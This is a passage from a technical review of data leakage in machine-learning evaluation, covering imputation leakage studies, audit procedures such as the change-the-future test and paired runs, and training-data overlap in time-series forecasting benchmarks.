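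This paper also replaced missing values with zeros, which is a poor method because it makes them indistinguishable from real zeros. When Kapoor and Narayanan used proper imputation instead, AdaBoost's accuracy stayed at 97.4%. Only 0.6% of the values were missing, so the method of filling them could have little effect.

### How the share of missing values changes the inflation

Kapoor and Narayanan used a simulation to test how the proportion of missing values affects results. They generated 2,000 records, half labelled war and half peace. Each record had one input, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for peace or 1 for war. They deleted between 0% and 95% of the input values, filled the gaps by running rfImpute on all the data, and trained a random forest on half the records. Accuracy on the other half rose as they deleted more values.

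A short calculation explains this odd result. With complete data, the best possible rule predicts war whenever the input exceeds 0.5, and it is right 69% of the time. Suppose a share m of the values is missing. If every fill reveals the outcome, the accuracy is

0.69(1 − m) + m

Without leakage, a missing input leaves the model to guess, so the accuracy is

0.69(1 − m) + 0.5m

The leak inflates accuracy by 0.5m, where m is the fraction of values missing. With 95% of the values missing, the leaking test would give an accuracy of 98% and the clean test 51%. The 0.5m figure is an upper limit, since some imputed values may not reveal the outcome. The inflation grows with the fraction missing, so it is larger when the model has less real information to predict from.

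### Large experiments that found little effect

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) seems to contradict the civil war result. Roth ran 29 leakage experiments on 2,047 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. In the core experiments, Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on each dataset both correctly and with one deliberate error, so the difference in AUC measures the effect of that error.

Fitting preparation steps on all the data made almost no difference. Roth gives an upper limit of 0.005 for the average change in AUC, although one condition falls slightly outside it. Scaling the variables, encoding the categories and reducing the number of dimensions on all the data lowered the AUC by 0.007. By comparison, choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040.

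Roth's definition of this type of leakage includes imputation, but the experiments tested only other steps, such as scaling, outlier removal, encoding, binning and calibration. The result therefore applies to imputation only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable for a column mean, which is an average over many rows, like the constants used in scaling. Roth expects such constants to cause a bias of order p/n, where p is the number of variables and n the number of rows. Scaling on all the data had a measured effect of 0.005 with 50 rows and close to zero with 200 or more.

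The analogy does not hold for imputation that copies a later value or depends on the outcome. Roth also excludes informative missingness from the study and advises checking this type of leakage in clinical or temporal work before giving it a low priority there.

Another experiment in the same study, which also did not test imputation, compared random folds with a rolling-origin test to measure the effect of ignoring time order. A control with shuffled rows and equally small training sets removed the effect of having less training data. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, ignoring time order raised the AUC by 0.023 on average, but it rose on only eight of them. On 92 series of currency prices, which should be almost unpredictable, the difference was −0.006.

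The average of 0.023 is rough. In the credit card fraud dataset, the difference was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 on all 284,000. Roth notes that inputs built from future values could inflate scores much more and that this experiment could not detect such inputs.

### A direct test of median imputation

Ankit Sharma tested imputation in 120 of the 600 paired comparisons in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, using eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits. Sharma deleted 20% of the input values completely at random and filled the gaps in each column with that column's median, computed either from the training rows or from all rows.

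Using all rows changed the AUC by −0.11 percentage points (95% interval −0.28 to 0.02), and the leaking version scored higher on only two of the eight datasets.

This result is unsurprising given how the gaps were filled. In both versions, every gap in a column receives the same number, so the fill cannot help a model distinguish test rows. Including the test rows changes that number only slightly. For a normally distributed variable in the largest medical dataset (569 records), the typical change would be about 0.03 standard deviations.

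The clean AUC was already above 0.95 on five of the eight datasets, which left little room for leakage to inflate it. But other kinds of leakage did raise the AUC in the same experiment. Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 1.52 points, and using the test outcomes to help select variables raised it by 1.93 points.

Sharma's tests also excluded the mechanisms that matter most in time-ordered data. Sharma deleted values at random, so the gaps carried no information about the outcome. Sharma split the data at random and never filled a gap with the next reading in a series. The benchmark leaves out temporal leakage, but Sharma says that filling historical rows with future information is one of the real cases that could have far larger effects.

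### Reading ahead in the Greenland lake data

*Supraglacial Lake Fate Is Knowable Long Before the Season Ends*, Hossain and Gani's study of meltwater lakes, comes closer to a forecasting benchmark. Its models predict whether, by the end of the season, a lake will drain quickly, drain slowly, freeze over or disappear under snow. The data cover 1,000 lakes in 2019, with 250 for each outcome. Hossain and Gani cut the record at 14 dates from 1 May to 31 December and trained a new model at each cutoff.

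They did this on data prepared in two ways. The conventional version interpolated across gaps, smoothed each value over a window centred on its date, and rescaled the data with statistics from the whole season. The past-only version filled gaps with the last observed value, smoothed over the preceding days, rescaled with statistics from the season so far, and detected outliers using only past values.

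The score is macro-recall, the share of lakes that the model classifies correctly, averaged over the four outcomes. These results use random folds.

| Cutoff | Past-only | Conventional | Advantage of conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 52.4% | 51.1% | −1.3 points |
| 1 July | 66.1% | 66.4% | 0.3 points |
| 1 September | 87.3% | 87.9% | 0.6 points |
| 31 December | 94.9% | 94.4% | −0.5 points |

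The conventional version led by at most 1.2 points at any cutoff with random folds, and by at most 1.3 points when the test lakes came from a drainage basin absent from the training data. At the mid-May cutoff, the past-only version led by 3.4 points with random folds and 2.6 points with held-out basins.

Hossain and Gani conclude that reading ahead adds at most 1.3 points. This is a limit on the net difference between the two versions, which differ in accuracy for other reasons too. At the 31 December cutoff, the record contains no later data, yet the scores still differ by 0.5 points. In mid-May, the version with less information did clearly better, so some other effect of the preparation must have outweighed any benefit from later data. A similar effect could partly hide a leak at other cutoffs.

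The study also cannot isolate the effect of interpolation, because it changed interpolation, smoothing and rescaling together. Interpolation might have raised accuracy while another step lowered it. The study does show that switching to past-only preparation reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, and did not change the date at which any outcome became predictable by the chosen standard.

### Why the effects differ

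The studies differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between them cannot assign a share of the difference to each cause.

| Case | What determined the leaking fill | Used the outcome | Effect of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil war, nearly empty test set | The row's outcome and similar rows | Yes | 0.14 to 0.31 AUC |
| Civil war, reused training data | The row's outcome and similar rows | Yes | 0.12 to 0.16 AUC for complex models, −0.02 to 0.06 for logistic regression |
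| *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* | The median of the column | No | −0.001 AUC |
| Greenland lakes | Readings on both sides of the gap | No | At most 1.3 points of recall, with other steps changed too |

Of the factors that affect how much leakage changes results, use of the outcome has the best experimental support, although the controlled tests concern encoding (replacing a category, such as a postcode, with a number) rather than imputation. In Roth's experiments, fitting the encoder on all the data raised the AUC by 0.0006 when the encoder ignored the outcome and by 0.021 when it replaced each category with its average outcome.

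Sharma repeated this second kind of encoding with random categories unrelated to the outcome. The inflation was 5.87 points with about two records per category, 1.24 points with ten and 0.61 points with 50. In a category of c records, each record's own outcome makes up roughly 1/c of the average, so smaller categories leak more. By the same reasoning, a value imputed from the outcomes of a few similar rows should leak more than one imputed from thousands, but neither study tested this.

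Kapoor and Narayanan did not rerun the faulty imputation of the civil war data with only the outcome left out, so the outcome's separate contribution is unknown. It is the most likely main cause, because the filled values for war and peace are completely separated.

As **the share of missing values** grew in the simulation, so did the inflation. The civil war papers fit this pattern, with the largest inflation on the test set that was 95% empty. In those papers, the complex models also gained 0.12 to 0.16 when 17.4% of the values were missing, so inflation does not require extreme missingness.

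The route by which later values enter is a plausible explanation, but these studies do not test it. Median imputation, which uses only the parameter route, had an effect close to zero, but none of them compared it with interpolation on the same data and split.

**Gap length and dependence over time** should determine how much that later reading helps. This is a mathematical argument, and none of the four studies varied either of them. Suppose a series has a constant mean and variance, and the correlation between values k days apart is φ^k. The last reading before the prediction is on day 0, the next is on day g, and the model has to predict the value on day H, which is no earlier than day g. If the fill reveals the reading on day g, the share of the forecast's error variance that it removes is

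φ^(2(H − g)) × (1 − φ^(2g)) / (1 − φ^(2H))

When the revealed reading is the target itself, H equals g and the share is 100% for any φ. This happens when a model recovers the next value from an interpolated fill. The benefit is much smaller if the target lies further ahead. With a reading on day 3 and a target on day 10, the results are as follows:

| Correlation from one day to the next (φ) | Error variance removed |
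|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 28% |

As φ approaches 1, the share approaches g/H, which is 30% here. A longer gap therefore leaks more, but only if the series changes slowly enough for the leaked reading to be relevant to the target.

This may explain the small effect in the Greenland data. Gaps in the satellite images lasted several days, and the 12-day smoothing window reached about six days ahead, while in May a lake's outcome was often still months away. The whole-season statistics did include data from that far ahead, but they gave the conventional version no visible advantage in May. A benchmark for predicting the next day's value would be much more vulnerable to the same interpolation.

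The type of split also affects the result. After correcting the imputation in Wang's data, Kapoor and Narayanan replaced the random folds with a chronological split. AdaBoost's AUC fell further, from 0.82 to 0.77, and the best logistic regression's fell from 0.81 to 0.80. The original imputation had added 0.12 to AdaBoost's AUC, so it mattered more than the split here. The new split also changed the amount of training data and required dropping one variable, so the 0.05 drop does not isolate the effect of time.

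A random split can also hide how much two-sided imputation inflates scores, because carry-forward can inflate scores on such a split too, as it did in the intensive-care data. If a researcher compared interpolation with carry-forward there, both scores could be too high, and the small difference between them would look like evidence that interpolation is harmless.

### Whether imputation leakage is negligible

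There is good evidence that imputation leakage is negligible under narrow conditions: the analyst fills each column with one constant estimated from many rows, without using the outcome, and the rows are independent of one another. Sharma tested this case directly, and Roth's results for similar constants agree. Estimating the constant from the training data alone is still better practice, since it takes almost no extra effort.

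The civil war case shows that the claim does not hold for imputation in general. Imputing training and test data together with a method that uses the outcome can produce a large and entirely false advantage, even when less than a fifth of the values are missing.

There is much less evidence on two-sided fills that ignore the outcome. The algebra shows that interpolation can reveal the next reading exactly, but in the Greenland study a conventional preparation that included interpolation gained little. In the electricity forecasts, later inputs were sometimes much more accurate, sometimes no different and sometimes worse. A small average effect in one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another with a shorter forecast horizon or longer gaps.

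None of these four studies directly measured how much two-sided imputation inflates results in forecasting benchmarks, so the typical inflation remains unknown. A direct measurement would keep the records, the chronological split and the model fixed, and change only whether imputation may use readings from after the prediction time. It would also have to repeat this comparison for different gap lengths and distances to the target.

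## How a leakage audit is carried out

A comparison of this kind measures a leak that somebody already suspects, but an audit also has to find unsuspected ones. In the central test, the auditor changes every record that became available after the prediction time, reruns the pipeline and checks whether the model's inputs stay the same. Any input that changes depends on later information.

The full audit has six steps:

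1. Declare the prediction time and the intended use, including what will be new when people use the model, such as new patients or new months.
2. List every operation that reads data, from the first database query to the final score.
3. Record which values each operation reads, both when it estimates its constants and when it applies them.
4. Test whether later records can change the model's inputs.
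5. Measure how much the score changes when the auditor closes the leak.
6. Report what the audit could not check.

The declaration comes first because the same operation can be legitimate for one use and a leak for another. It should also specify whether a record that arrives exactly at the prediction time counts as available. Baygin and colleagues ask researchers to state the independent unit, the selection procedure and the handling of missing data, and to assign every operation that learns from data to a training set. They think it is not enough to say that a study used ten-fold cross-validation.

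For the dialysis example, the list of operations might look like this:

| Operation | What it reads to produce the row for 3 March | Available that evening? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry creatinine forward | The reading for 2 March | Yes |
| Interpolate creatinine | The readings for 2 and 4 March | No, the 4 March reading arrived on 5 March |
| Rescale by the column's range | Every reading in the finished table | No |
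| Drop patients with fewer than four readings | Every reading of the stay | No |
| Label the row | Dialysis records up to 10 March | No, so the row cannot serve as training data before then |

Published papers rarely describe data processing in enough detail for an audit, so the auditor needs the code or a processing log. The fusion-data software that Michoski and colleagues describe keeps a machine-readable record of how it processed the data, so others can replay the steps exactly. The record has to include the order of the steps, since smoothing the data before filling gaps gives different values from doing so afterward.

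### The change-the-future test

Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, states the condition behind the test exactly. Let F(D, t) be what a pipeline produces for a prediction at time t from the records D. The pipeline is free of leakage from later records if

F(D, t) = F(D′, t)

for every t and every D′ that agrees with D on all records available by t. The idea comes from computer security, where a program is safe if changing its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Here the later records take the place of the secrets.

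The condition covers every date and every possible change, but a test can try only some of them. A single failure proves that the pipeline leaks, but a pipeline that passes may still leak on dates or under changes that were not tested.

```
for each cut date t:
    baseline = build(records, t)
    later = records with an availability time after t

    for each of several random seeds:
        changed = records, with random new values for those in later
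        if build(changed, t) differs from baseline:
            report a leak at t

    shortened = records without those in later
    if build(shortened, t) differs from baseline:
        report a leak at t

    control = records, with random new values for those NOT in later
    if build(control, t) equals baseline:
        report that the test did not work
```

The function `build` starts from the raw records and repeats everything the benchmark does to them, including filling in missing values, smoothing, rescaling and choosing variables. It returns the model's inputs for time t, along with the training rows and their labels. Including the labels lets the test also detect training outcomes that nobody could have known at t.

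The auditor has to change the raw records before any processing. *Spotting Leakage Before It Wrecks Your Backtest* (Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas, 2026) does this by intercepting the function that loads the data, so the stored files and the rest of the pipeline stay unchanged. It tests one data source at a time, which shows where a leak comes from.

His example forecasts energy demand from weather data. The weather source failed the test because the query accepted forecasts published exactly at the start of the forecast period, but it should have accepted only earlier ones. Changing "less than or equal to" to "less than" fixed the query.

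The control at the end of the pseudocode also comes from his procedure. If changing the permitted data has no effect either, the changes probably never reached the model, and the main test is inconclusive.

### A worked example with six rows

In this table, readings are missing for days 3 and 5. The pipeline fills these gaps by carry-forward in one column and by linear interpolation in another. Each reading becomes available on its own day. The auditor sets the cut at the evening of day 3 and changes the later readings from 18 to 40 and from 20 to 7.

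| Day | Original reading | Carried forward | Interpolated | Changed reading | Carried forward, rerun | Interpolated, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | – | 12 | 15 | – | 12 | 26 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | – | 18 | 19 | – | 40 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only days 1 to 3 matter for this cut. The carried-forward column is the same in both runs, so it passes. The interpolated column fails because its value for day 3 changes from 15 to 26.

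Deleting the later readings leads to the same conclusion. Without a reading after day 3 to interpolate from, the software either leaves day 3 blank or repeats the 12, and neither matches the original 15.

### Choosing the cut dates

The interpolated column fails at the cuts on days 3 and 5 but passes at all the others, because interpolation leaks only when a gap is still open at the cut. An auditor who tried only days 2 and 4 would miss the leak.

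Random cut dates can miss a leak that affects few dates. If the leak affects a share p of the dates, k random cuts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. With 2% of dates affected, 20 cuts miss the leak 67% of the time, and the auditor needs 149 cuts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

An audit is more efficient when it tests dates at which each operation is likely to fail. For filling rules, these are dates inside gaps, including long gaps and gaps at the start of the record. For data that arrive late, they are the moments just before and just after publication. The dates should also cover different seasons and years, because one model's leak in the British electricity forecasts appeared almost only in summer.

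### Choosing the changes, seeds and tolerance

Changing a later value can fail to reveal a leak if the pipeline converts that value to a coarser form. Suppose an input records whether tomorrow's reading is above 100. Raising that reading from 120 to 1,200 leaves the input unchanged, but lowering it to 50 changes the input and reveals the leak. The auditor should therefore test both higher and lower values and repeat the test with several random seeds.

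Multiplying all later values by the same number is also risky, because their order stays the same and the output of a pipeline that uses only ranks would not change. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas draws a separate factor between 5 and 15 for each row. This still leaves zeros and blanks unchanged, so it can't reveal a leak through whether a later value exists. Deleting later records can, which is one reason to run both versions of the test.

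*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a detector that checks formulas that calculate trading signals from share prices. Some of these formulas contain indexing mistakes. In the programming library NumPy, a negative position counts back from the end of a list. A formula that looks back 200 rows from row 150 therefore reads row −50, which in a list of 1,000 rows is row 950.

A formula might read position −50, counted from the end of the data, which is row 950 in the full table. If the auditor changes only the rows from 960 onwards, row 950 stays the same and the formula passes. If she deletes those rows instead, position −50 becomes row 910, and the result changes, which reveals the mistake. The same detector keeps the changed prices consistent with one another, so that a day's highest price is never below its lowest. Otherwise, a cleaning step might discard the changed rows as errors.

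The pipeline's own random seeds have to stay fixed, or two runs will differ for reasons unrelated to later data. The auditor can run the unchanged pipeline several times, note the largest difference between runs and set the tolerance just above it. If `build` uses no random numbers, the tolerance needs to cover only rounding.

A loose tolerance can hide leaks through averages, because changing a single reading barely moves the mean of a long series. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas's code accepts a difference of about 0.001 for a value of 100. If a missing value is filled with the mean of 100,000 readings, raising one reading by 50 moves the filled value by only 0.0005, and the pipeline passes despite the leak. The test therefore changes all later records together.

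### Why the imputer must be refitted

Many pipelines estimate their fill values for missing data once and save them. If the auditor changes the data but reuses the saved values, the test cannot detect that those values came from later readings.

In the six-row table, the mean of the four readings is 15. A pipeline that saved this mean would fill day 3 with 15 both before and after the change, so it would pass. If the auditor re-estimates the mean from the changed readings, it is 17.25, and the pipeline fails. The same applies to saved rescaling constants, lists of selected variables and neural imputers trained on the whole record.

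Retraining a large imputer for every cut date can take a lot of compute. Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas reduces the compute needed by testing on a short training and forecast period. An auditor who lacks the compute to retrain the imputer can check which dates its training data covered and report that she did not test it.

### Comparing inputs or forecasts

Gonzalez Lopez de Murillas compares the final forecasts, whereas the pseudocode compares the inputs. Comparing forecasts covers the whole pipeline, including model training, but as he points out, an unchanged forecast does not prove that nothing leaked. The model may have ignored the leaked input in that run. Many models will be run on a benchmark's data, and another one might use that input, so it is safer to require identical inputs.

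Neither comparison can detect an error in the availability times. The code in his example assumes that each demand reading is available as soon as it occurs. If readings arrived a day later, the test would treat them as permitted data and leave them unchanged. The test also misses decisions that people made after looking at the full record, because rerunning the code does not repeat those decisions. It passes carry-forward even where the repeated values make patients recognisable, so the identity test is needed to check for that.

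### Other methods and what they need

The change-the-future test requires raw records and working code, which outside auditors often lack. The other methods require different kinds of access and miss different kinds of leakage.

| Method | Access needed | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-the-future test | Raw records, availability times, working code | Any effect of later records at the dates tried | Wrong availability times, untested dates, decisions made by hand |
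| Time-stamp check | Availability times of the inputs | Records used before they arrived | Later values inside fills and fitted constants |
| Static analysis | Source code | Leaks at any date, without running the code | Wrong availability times, steps outside the code |
| Planted signals | Working code, no real data | How far back a later value reaches, and how strongly | Leaks that arise only with real data |
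| Paired runs | Data, code and a clean version of the pipeline | The effect on the score | Leaks present in both versions |
| Shuffled outcomes | Data, outcomes and working code | Preparation steps that use the outcome | Later readings that leak without using the outcome |
| Search of the finished table | The table alone | Straight lines, repeated values, copied segments | Fills that leave no pattern |

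### Time-stamp checks and static analysis

A time-stamp check compares each input's availability time with the prediction time. It takes little effort and can cover every row. But a filled value usually has no availability time of its own, so a check of row dates would not flag the interpolated 15.

An auditor assigns each calculated value the latest availability time among its inputs. In the six-row table, the carried-forward fill for day 3 gets day 2, the interpolated fill gets day 4, and the column mean gets day 6. Only the carried-forward fill is acceptable for a prediction on day 3.

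Fonseca turns this rule into static analysis, which examines code without running it. The checker works through the pipeline and assigns each result the latest time among its inputs. It accepts a prediction made at time t only if the prediction's assigned time is no later than t. Giving a value a new date doesn't change the result of the check, because the checker keeps the times of the original inputs.

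He compared the checker with two tests that run the code, using 53 small pipelines, nearly all synthetic. The two-run test changed later data at selected dates, and the tiling test compared results across shifted windows of data.

| Method | Leaking pipelines missed (of 33) | Clean pipelines rejected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Static checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run test | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling test | 33 | 0 |

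Fonseca designed the leaks to evade the tests, for example by placing them between the dates tried or behind a threshold. The figures therefore show that the tests can miss real leaks when auditors choose dates and changes carelessly, but not how often such tests fail in practice. In a separate check on market data, the two-run test found four of five leaks. It missed the fifth, in weekly data, because none of the dates tried fell where the leak changed the result.

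The 15 false alarms occurred because the checker tracks which inputs a calculation uses without testing whether they affect the result. For example, if a pipeline subtracts tomorrow's price from itself, the result is always zero and leaks nothing, but the checker flags it because tomorrow's price was an input.

Fonseca also proves that no program can correctly certify every clean pipeline if availability times may depend on the data values. For example, a pipeline might treat alarming laboratory results as available within an hour and normal ones after a day. His checker therefore accepts only pipelines whose availability times follow from a schedule or a recorded date, and it does not check that those dates are right.

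Some tools work on ordinary notebook code. Roth cites one by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that tracks whether data belong to the training or test set, and 93% of its warnings are correct (its precision). Precision does not measure how many leaks a tool misses. A tool that tracks only set membership would also have no basis for flagging interpolation within the test period.

### Planted signals

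An auditor can also run the pipeline on an artificial record with an obvious event after the cut and check whether the event changes earlier values. If every reading is zero except for a 100 on day 4, and day 3 is missing, interpolation fills day 3 with 50. A centred three-day average of the same record with no gap gives 33.3 on day 3. A nonzero value on day 3 shows that the later reading leaked, and its size shows how much weight that reading received.

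*Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (Sopasakis and Sopasakis, 2026) includes such a test in its proposed design for EEG studies, which record electrical activity in the brain. The design is meant to test whether brain activity before an event contains anything that earlier information cannot explain, so even a slight leak from after the event could be mistaken for a discovery.

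Common filters that run over a recording both forwards and backwards can mix later activity into earlier moments. To check for this, researchers first lock the pipeline so that nobody can adjust it after seeing results. They then insert sudden spikes, steps and ringing patterns after the cut-off. No measurement from before the cut-off may change by more than a tolerance set in advance.

The study tested the full procedure only on simulated data. The leakage check blocked the result in all 1,200 simulated datasets that contained a deliberate leak. The leak was meant to be obvious, so the test does not measure how well the check would find subtle leaks.

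Planted signals are useful when the real data are confidential, since the auditor needs only the code. They are most informative for fixed rules such as interpolation and smoothing. Neural and nearest-neighbour imputers may behave differently on an artificial record than on real data, so passing the test is weaker evidence that they don't leak.

### Paired runs

Once the auditor has found a leak, she can measure its effect by running a leaking and a clean version of the pipeline on the same test rows, with the same splits and random seeds. If the clean version cannot produce values for some rows, she should score both versions only on the rows they share. Otherwise, part of the difference in scores comes from the choice of rows.

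*bioLeak* includes a function for this comparison. With fewer than five paired repeats, the function reports only the estimated difference. It adds a significance test with five or more repeats and a confidence interval with ten or more. *bioLeak* recommends at least 20. The function gives no significance test if the two versions used different splits.

The package's case study shows why the clean and leaking versions of a pipeline should differ in only one respect. The task was to predict three-year survival in ovarian cancer from gene activity in 2,015 samples from 14 studies. The clean pipeline had an AUC of 0.610 and the leaking one 0.810, but the pipelines differed in three ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one difference.

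| Change, in the order applied | AUC after the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pipeline | 0.610 | |
| Stop restricting the model to 100 genes | 0.682 | 0.072 |
| Let samples from one study enter both training and test sets | 0.717 | 0.035 |
| Add three leaking variables | 0.810 | 0.093 |

The first 0.072 comes from using more genes, which a model may legitimately do, so it is not leakage. An auditor who compared only the two end points would have attributed it to leakage. The shares could also differ if the changes were made in a different order.

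Paired runs can't reveal a leak that both versions contain. If both use revised statistics, for instance, the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the revisions. An unchanged score may also mean that the model didn't rely on the leaked value, that the score was already near its maximum, or that another change in the clean version offset the leak. The auditor should therefore report a leak that the change-the-future test found even if closing it doesn't change the score.

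### Why a shuffled-outcome test can pass a leaking pipeline

Shuffling the outcomes at random breaks their connection with the inputs. An auditor can do this in two ways, which answer different questions.

The quicker way is to score the model's existing predictions against shuffled outcomes. If the real score is well above the shuffled scores, the predictions contain some signal, but it may be genuine rather than leakage. In *bioLeak*'s simulations, this test flagged 84% of clean pipelines when the data contained a real signal.

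When the data contained no real signal, the test flagged pipelines with a look-ahead leak in only 6% to 9% of runs, the same rate as for clean pipelines. The leaked variable was a later value of a biomarker, which was unrelated to the outcome when there was no real signal. With a real signal, the same leak raised the AUC by 0.028 on average, but the test could not distinguish that gain from the real signal.

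The more demanding way is to shuffle the outcomes first and then rerun everything, including the imputation. A pipeline without leakage should then have an AUC of about 0.5. The regression that fills missing creatinine from the patient's outcome will now use the shuffled outcomes, so the model can still predict them from the filled-in values, and its AUC will be far above 0.5. The test catches this leak only if the auditor shuffles before the imputation.

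Interpolation passes even this version of the test. The filled value still depends on the patient's next creatinine reading, but that reading is unrelated to the shuffled outcome, so the AUC falls to about 0.5, as it would for a clean pipeline. Shuffling therefore detects preparation steps that use the outcome, but detecting two-sided fills that ignore the outcome requires the change-the-future test.

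### What *bioLeak* adds

Besides paired runs and shuffling, *bioLeak* checks for near-duplicate records, links between the split and groups such as hospitals, and variables that predict the outcome suspiciously well. It needs the data, the outcomes and the fitted model's predictions.

The package's scan for suspicious variables flags only those that score at least 0.9. In the ovarian cancer study, it missed a leaking variable that was the outcome itself with random noise added, which scored 0.540. A second scan, which considers all variables together, separated the leaking data (p = 0.01) from the clean data (p = 0.27). However, this scan also reacts to genuine signal, so a positive result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a leak.

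None of these checks compares availability times with prediction times. The package can keep training data earlier than test data and leave a gap between them, but it cannot detect values that were interpolated before it received the data. Its documentation states that the package does not prove the absence of leakage.

### The smallest inflation an audit could detect

"No significant inflation" means little unless the audit was able to detect inflation that matters. Suppose a benchmark covers 50 river gauges, each with its own score between 0 and 1. The auditor runs both versions of the pipeline on every gauge, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. For n independent gauges, the smallest average inflation that a standard test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is about

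2.8 × 0.04 / √n

With 50 river gauges, the smallest inflation the audit can reliably detect is 0.016. If the measured difference is 0.004, its 95% interval runs from −0.007 to 0.015, so the audit can't rule out an inflation of 0.015. An inflation that large could explain the whole lead of a model that beat its rival by 0.01. To detect an inflation of 0.005, the auditor would need about 500 gauges, and more if gauges on the same river tend to move together.

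Repeating the test with new random splits doesn't solve this problem. In *bioLeak*'s case study, 20 paired repeats gave a difference of 0.180 with an interval of only 0.172 to 0.186. All the repeats reused the same patients, so the interval reflects how the difference varies between splits, not how it might vary with new patients.

Roth reports that, with 2,047 datasets, the study could detect effects as small as 0.057 standard deviations of the paired differences. For choosing a model by its test score, the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.043 AUC, so the smallest detectable effect is roughly 0.0025 AUC. An audit of a single benchmark will rarely be able to detect effects that small.

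A formula may not describe the detection limit of an audit that combines several checks. The auditor can estimate the limit by planting effects of known size and counting how often the full procedure still gives a clean result. Sopasakis and Sopasakis did this with the effect their EEG design looks for, a change in brain activity measured in microvolts per second. One version of their analysis could reliably rule out effects of 15 or more, and the other only effects of 30 or more. When the planted effect was 20, the less sensitive version still gave a clean result in about 30% of simulations.

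### When only a filled table remains

Sometimes the benchmark's creators kept only the filled table and discarded the raw data. Running the change-the-future test on that table gives a false pass for the filling step, though the test still works for later steps such as rescaling. If an auditor changes day 4 in the filled six-row table, the 15 on day 3 stays the same because the interpolation happened earlier.

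The table may contain traces of how someone filled it. A linearly interpolated value lies on a straight line between its neighbours, so

x(s − 1) − 2x(s) + x(s + 1) = 0

In the interpolated column of the six-row table, this expression is 1 on day 2, 0 on day 3, −2 on day 4 and 0 on day 5. The zeros fall on the two filled days. A longer gap produces a run of zeros. Other signs of filling include values with more decimal places than the instrument records, long runs of one repeated value from carry-forward, and a single number that recurs throughout a column where someone filled gaps with the mean.

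Real readings can lie on a straight line by chance, especially if they are rounded and change slowly. The auditor should therefore compare the number of readings that do so with the number in a similar series known to be complete. Values filled in by regressions and neural networks usually leave no such simple pattern. Centred smoothing may have replaced every original reading.

If the traces are clear, the auditor can replace the suspected fills with carry-forward values and rerun the model on the same test rows. The change in score estimates how much the original fills improved it, although carry-forward may also be less accurate for reasons unrelated to leakage.

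Collections of time series can also leak if one series contains the future of another. *tsdataleaks* (2024) describes an R package that searches forecasting competitions for this kind of leakage. The package takes the last part of each training series and looks for segments of other series that correlate with it almost perfectly. In the paper's example, the end of series y matches observations 1 to 5 of series x, so observations 6 to 10 of x can supply the values that competitors are supposed to predict for y. A match at the end of x would not help, because x has no later observations.

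It is better to recover the raw data where possible, as Kapoor and Narayanan did by going back to the original civil war records. If the raw data are lost, the audit report should list the filling of missing values as unchecked, even if the finished table passed every test. The creators can still freeze the model and score it on records collected afterwards, saving the raw values and their arrival times from the start.

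## Models trained on data from the test period

A pipeline can pass every test described so far and still give an inflated score, because the model may have been trained on data from the test period. Many current models are pretrained, meaning that a developer trains them once on a huge collection of data and other people then apply them to new tasks.

The change-the-future test can't detect what a model has already learned from test-period data, because changing the later records and rebuilding the inputs doesn't alter the model's parameters. Suppose a hospital had published the creatinine table and a developer had used it for training. Even if every input for the evening of 3 March were correct, the model might still reproduce the 4 March reading from its training data.

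### Overlap in time-series models

Time series foundation models are supposed to forecast series they never trained on, but their training collections are so broad that this is hard to guarantee. *TS-Arena* (2026), which presents a live forecasting platform, distinguishes direct overlap, where the training data contain the test series itself, from indirect overlap, where they contain a related series from the same period. For example, a model trained on a city's bus journeys has information about metro journeys in the same months, even if the metro series was kept out of its training data, because the two rise and fall together.

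*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks built from 96 public datasets, relies on self-reporting. Anyone who submits a pretrained model must report, for each task, whether the model was trained on any part of that task's dataset at the same frequency. Shchur and colleagues see no practical alternative for a public benchmark, because detecting a model's training data from the outside is still an unsolved problem.

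The rule applies only to the dataset itself, not to related series. It also exempts versions of the dataset at other frequencies, although the benchmark uses some datasets at several frequencies. A developer could train a model on hourly electricity data from Texas, which contain everything in the daily series, and report no overlap on the daily task.

When a developer reports that a model's training data overlaps with a task, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest single-series model without any overlap when the benchmark came out. Dropping the task for that model alone would make its average incomparable with other models' averages, and dropping it for every model could shrink the benchmark with each new submission.

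The substitution pulls a model's average towards that of Chronos-Bolt, so reporting an overlap hurts models stronger than Chronos-Bolt and helps weaker ones. The effect is largest for Moirai-2.0, which had overlaps on 28 of the 100 tasks. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks on which any other model had an overlap, the ranking of the remaining models didn't change.

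GIFT-Eval, an older benchmark with 97 tasks, reserves a fixed test set that developers are supposed to keep out of training. It also flags models whose developers disclose that their training data overlaps with it. *TS-Arena* argues that a flag doesn't show how much the overlap raised a model's score, and that a reserved test set can end up in a later model's training data once it is public.

Reused datasets can also contain values that someone else filled in where data was missing. fev-bench takes 21 of its tasks from GIFT-Eval, which collected its data from older sources. If anyone interpolated across a gap at any of these stages, a report on training overlap wouldn't show it.

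Data revisions cause a similar problem. The monthly US economic data in fev-bench come from a single August 2025 snapshot, but the tasks test forecasts from 20 successive cutoff dates. Forecasts from the earlier dates therefore use figures that include revisions made after those dates.

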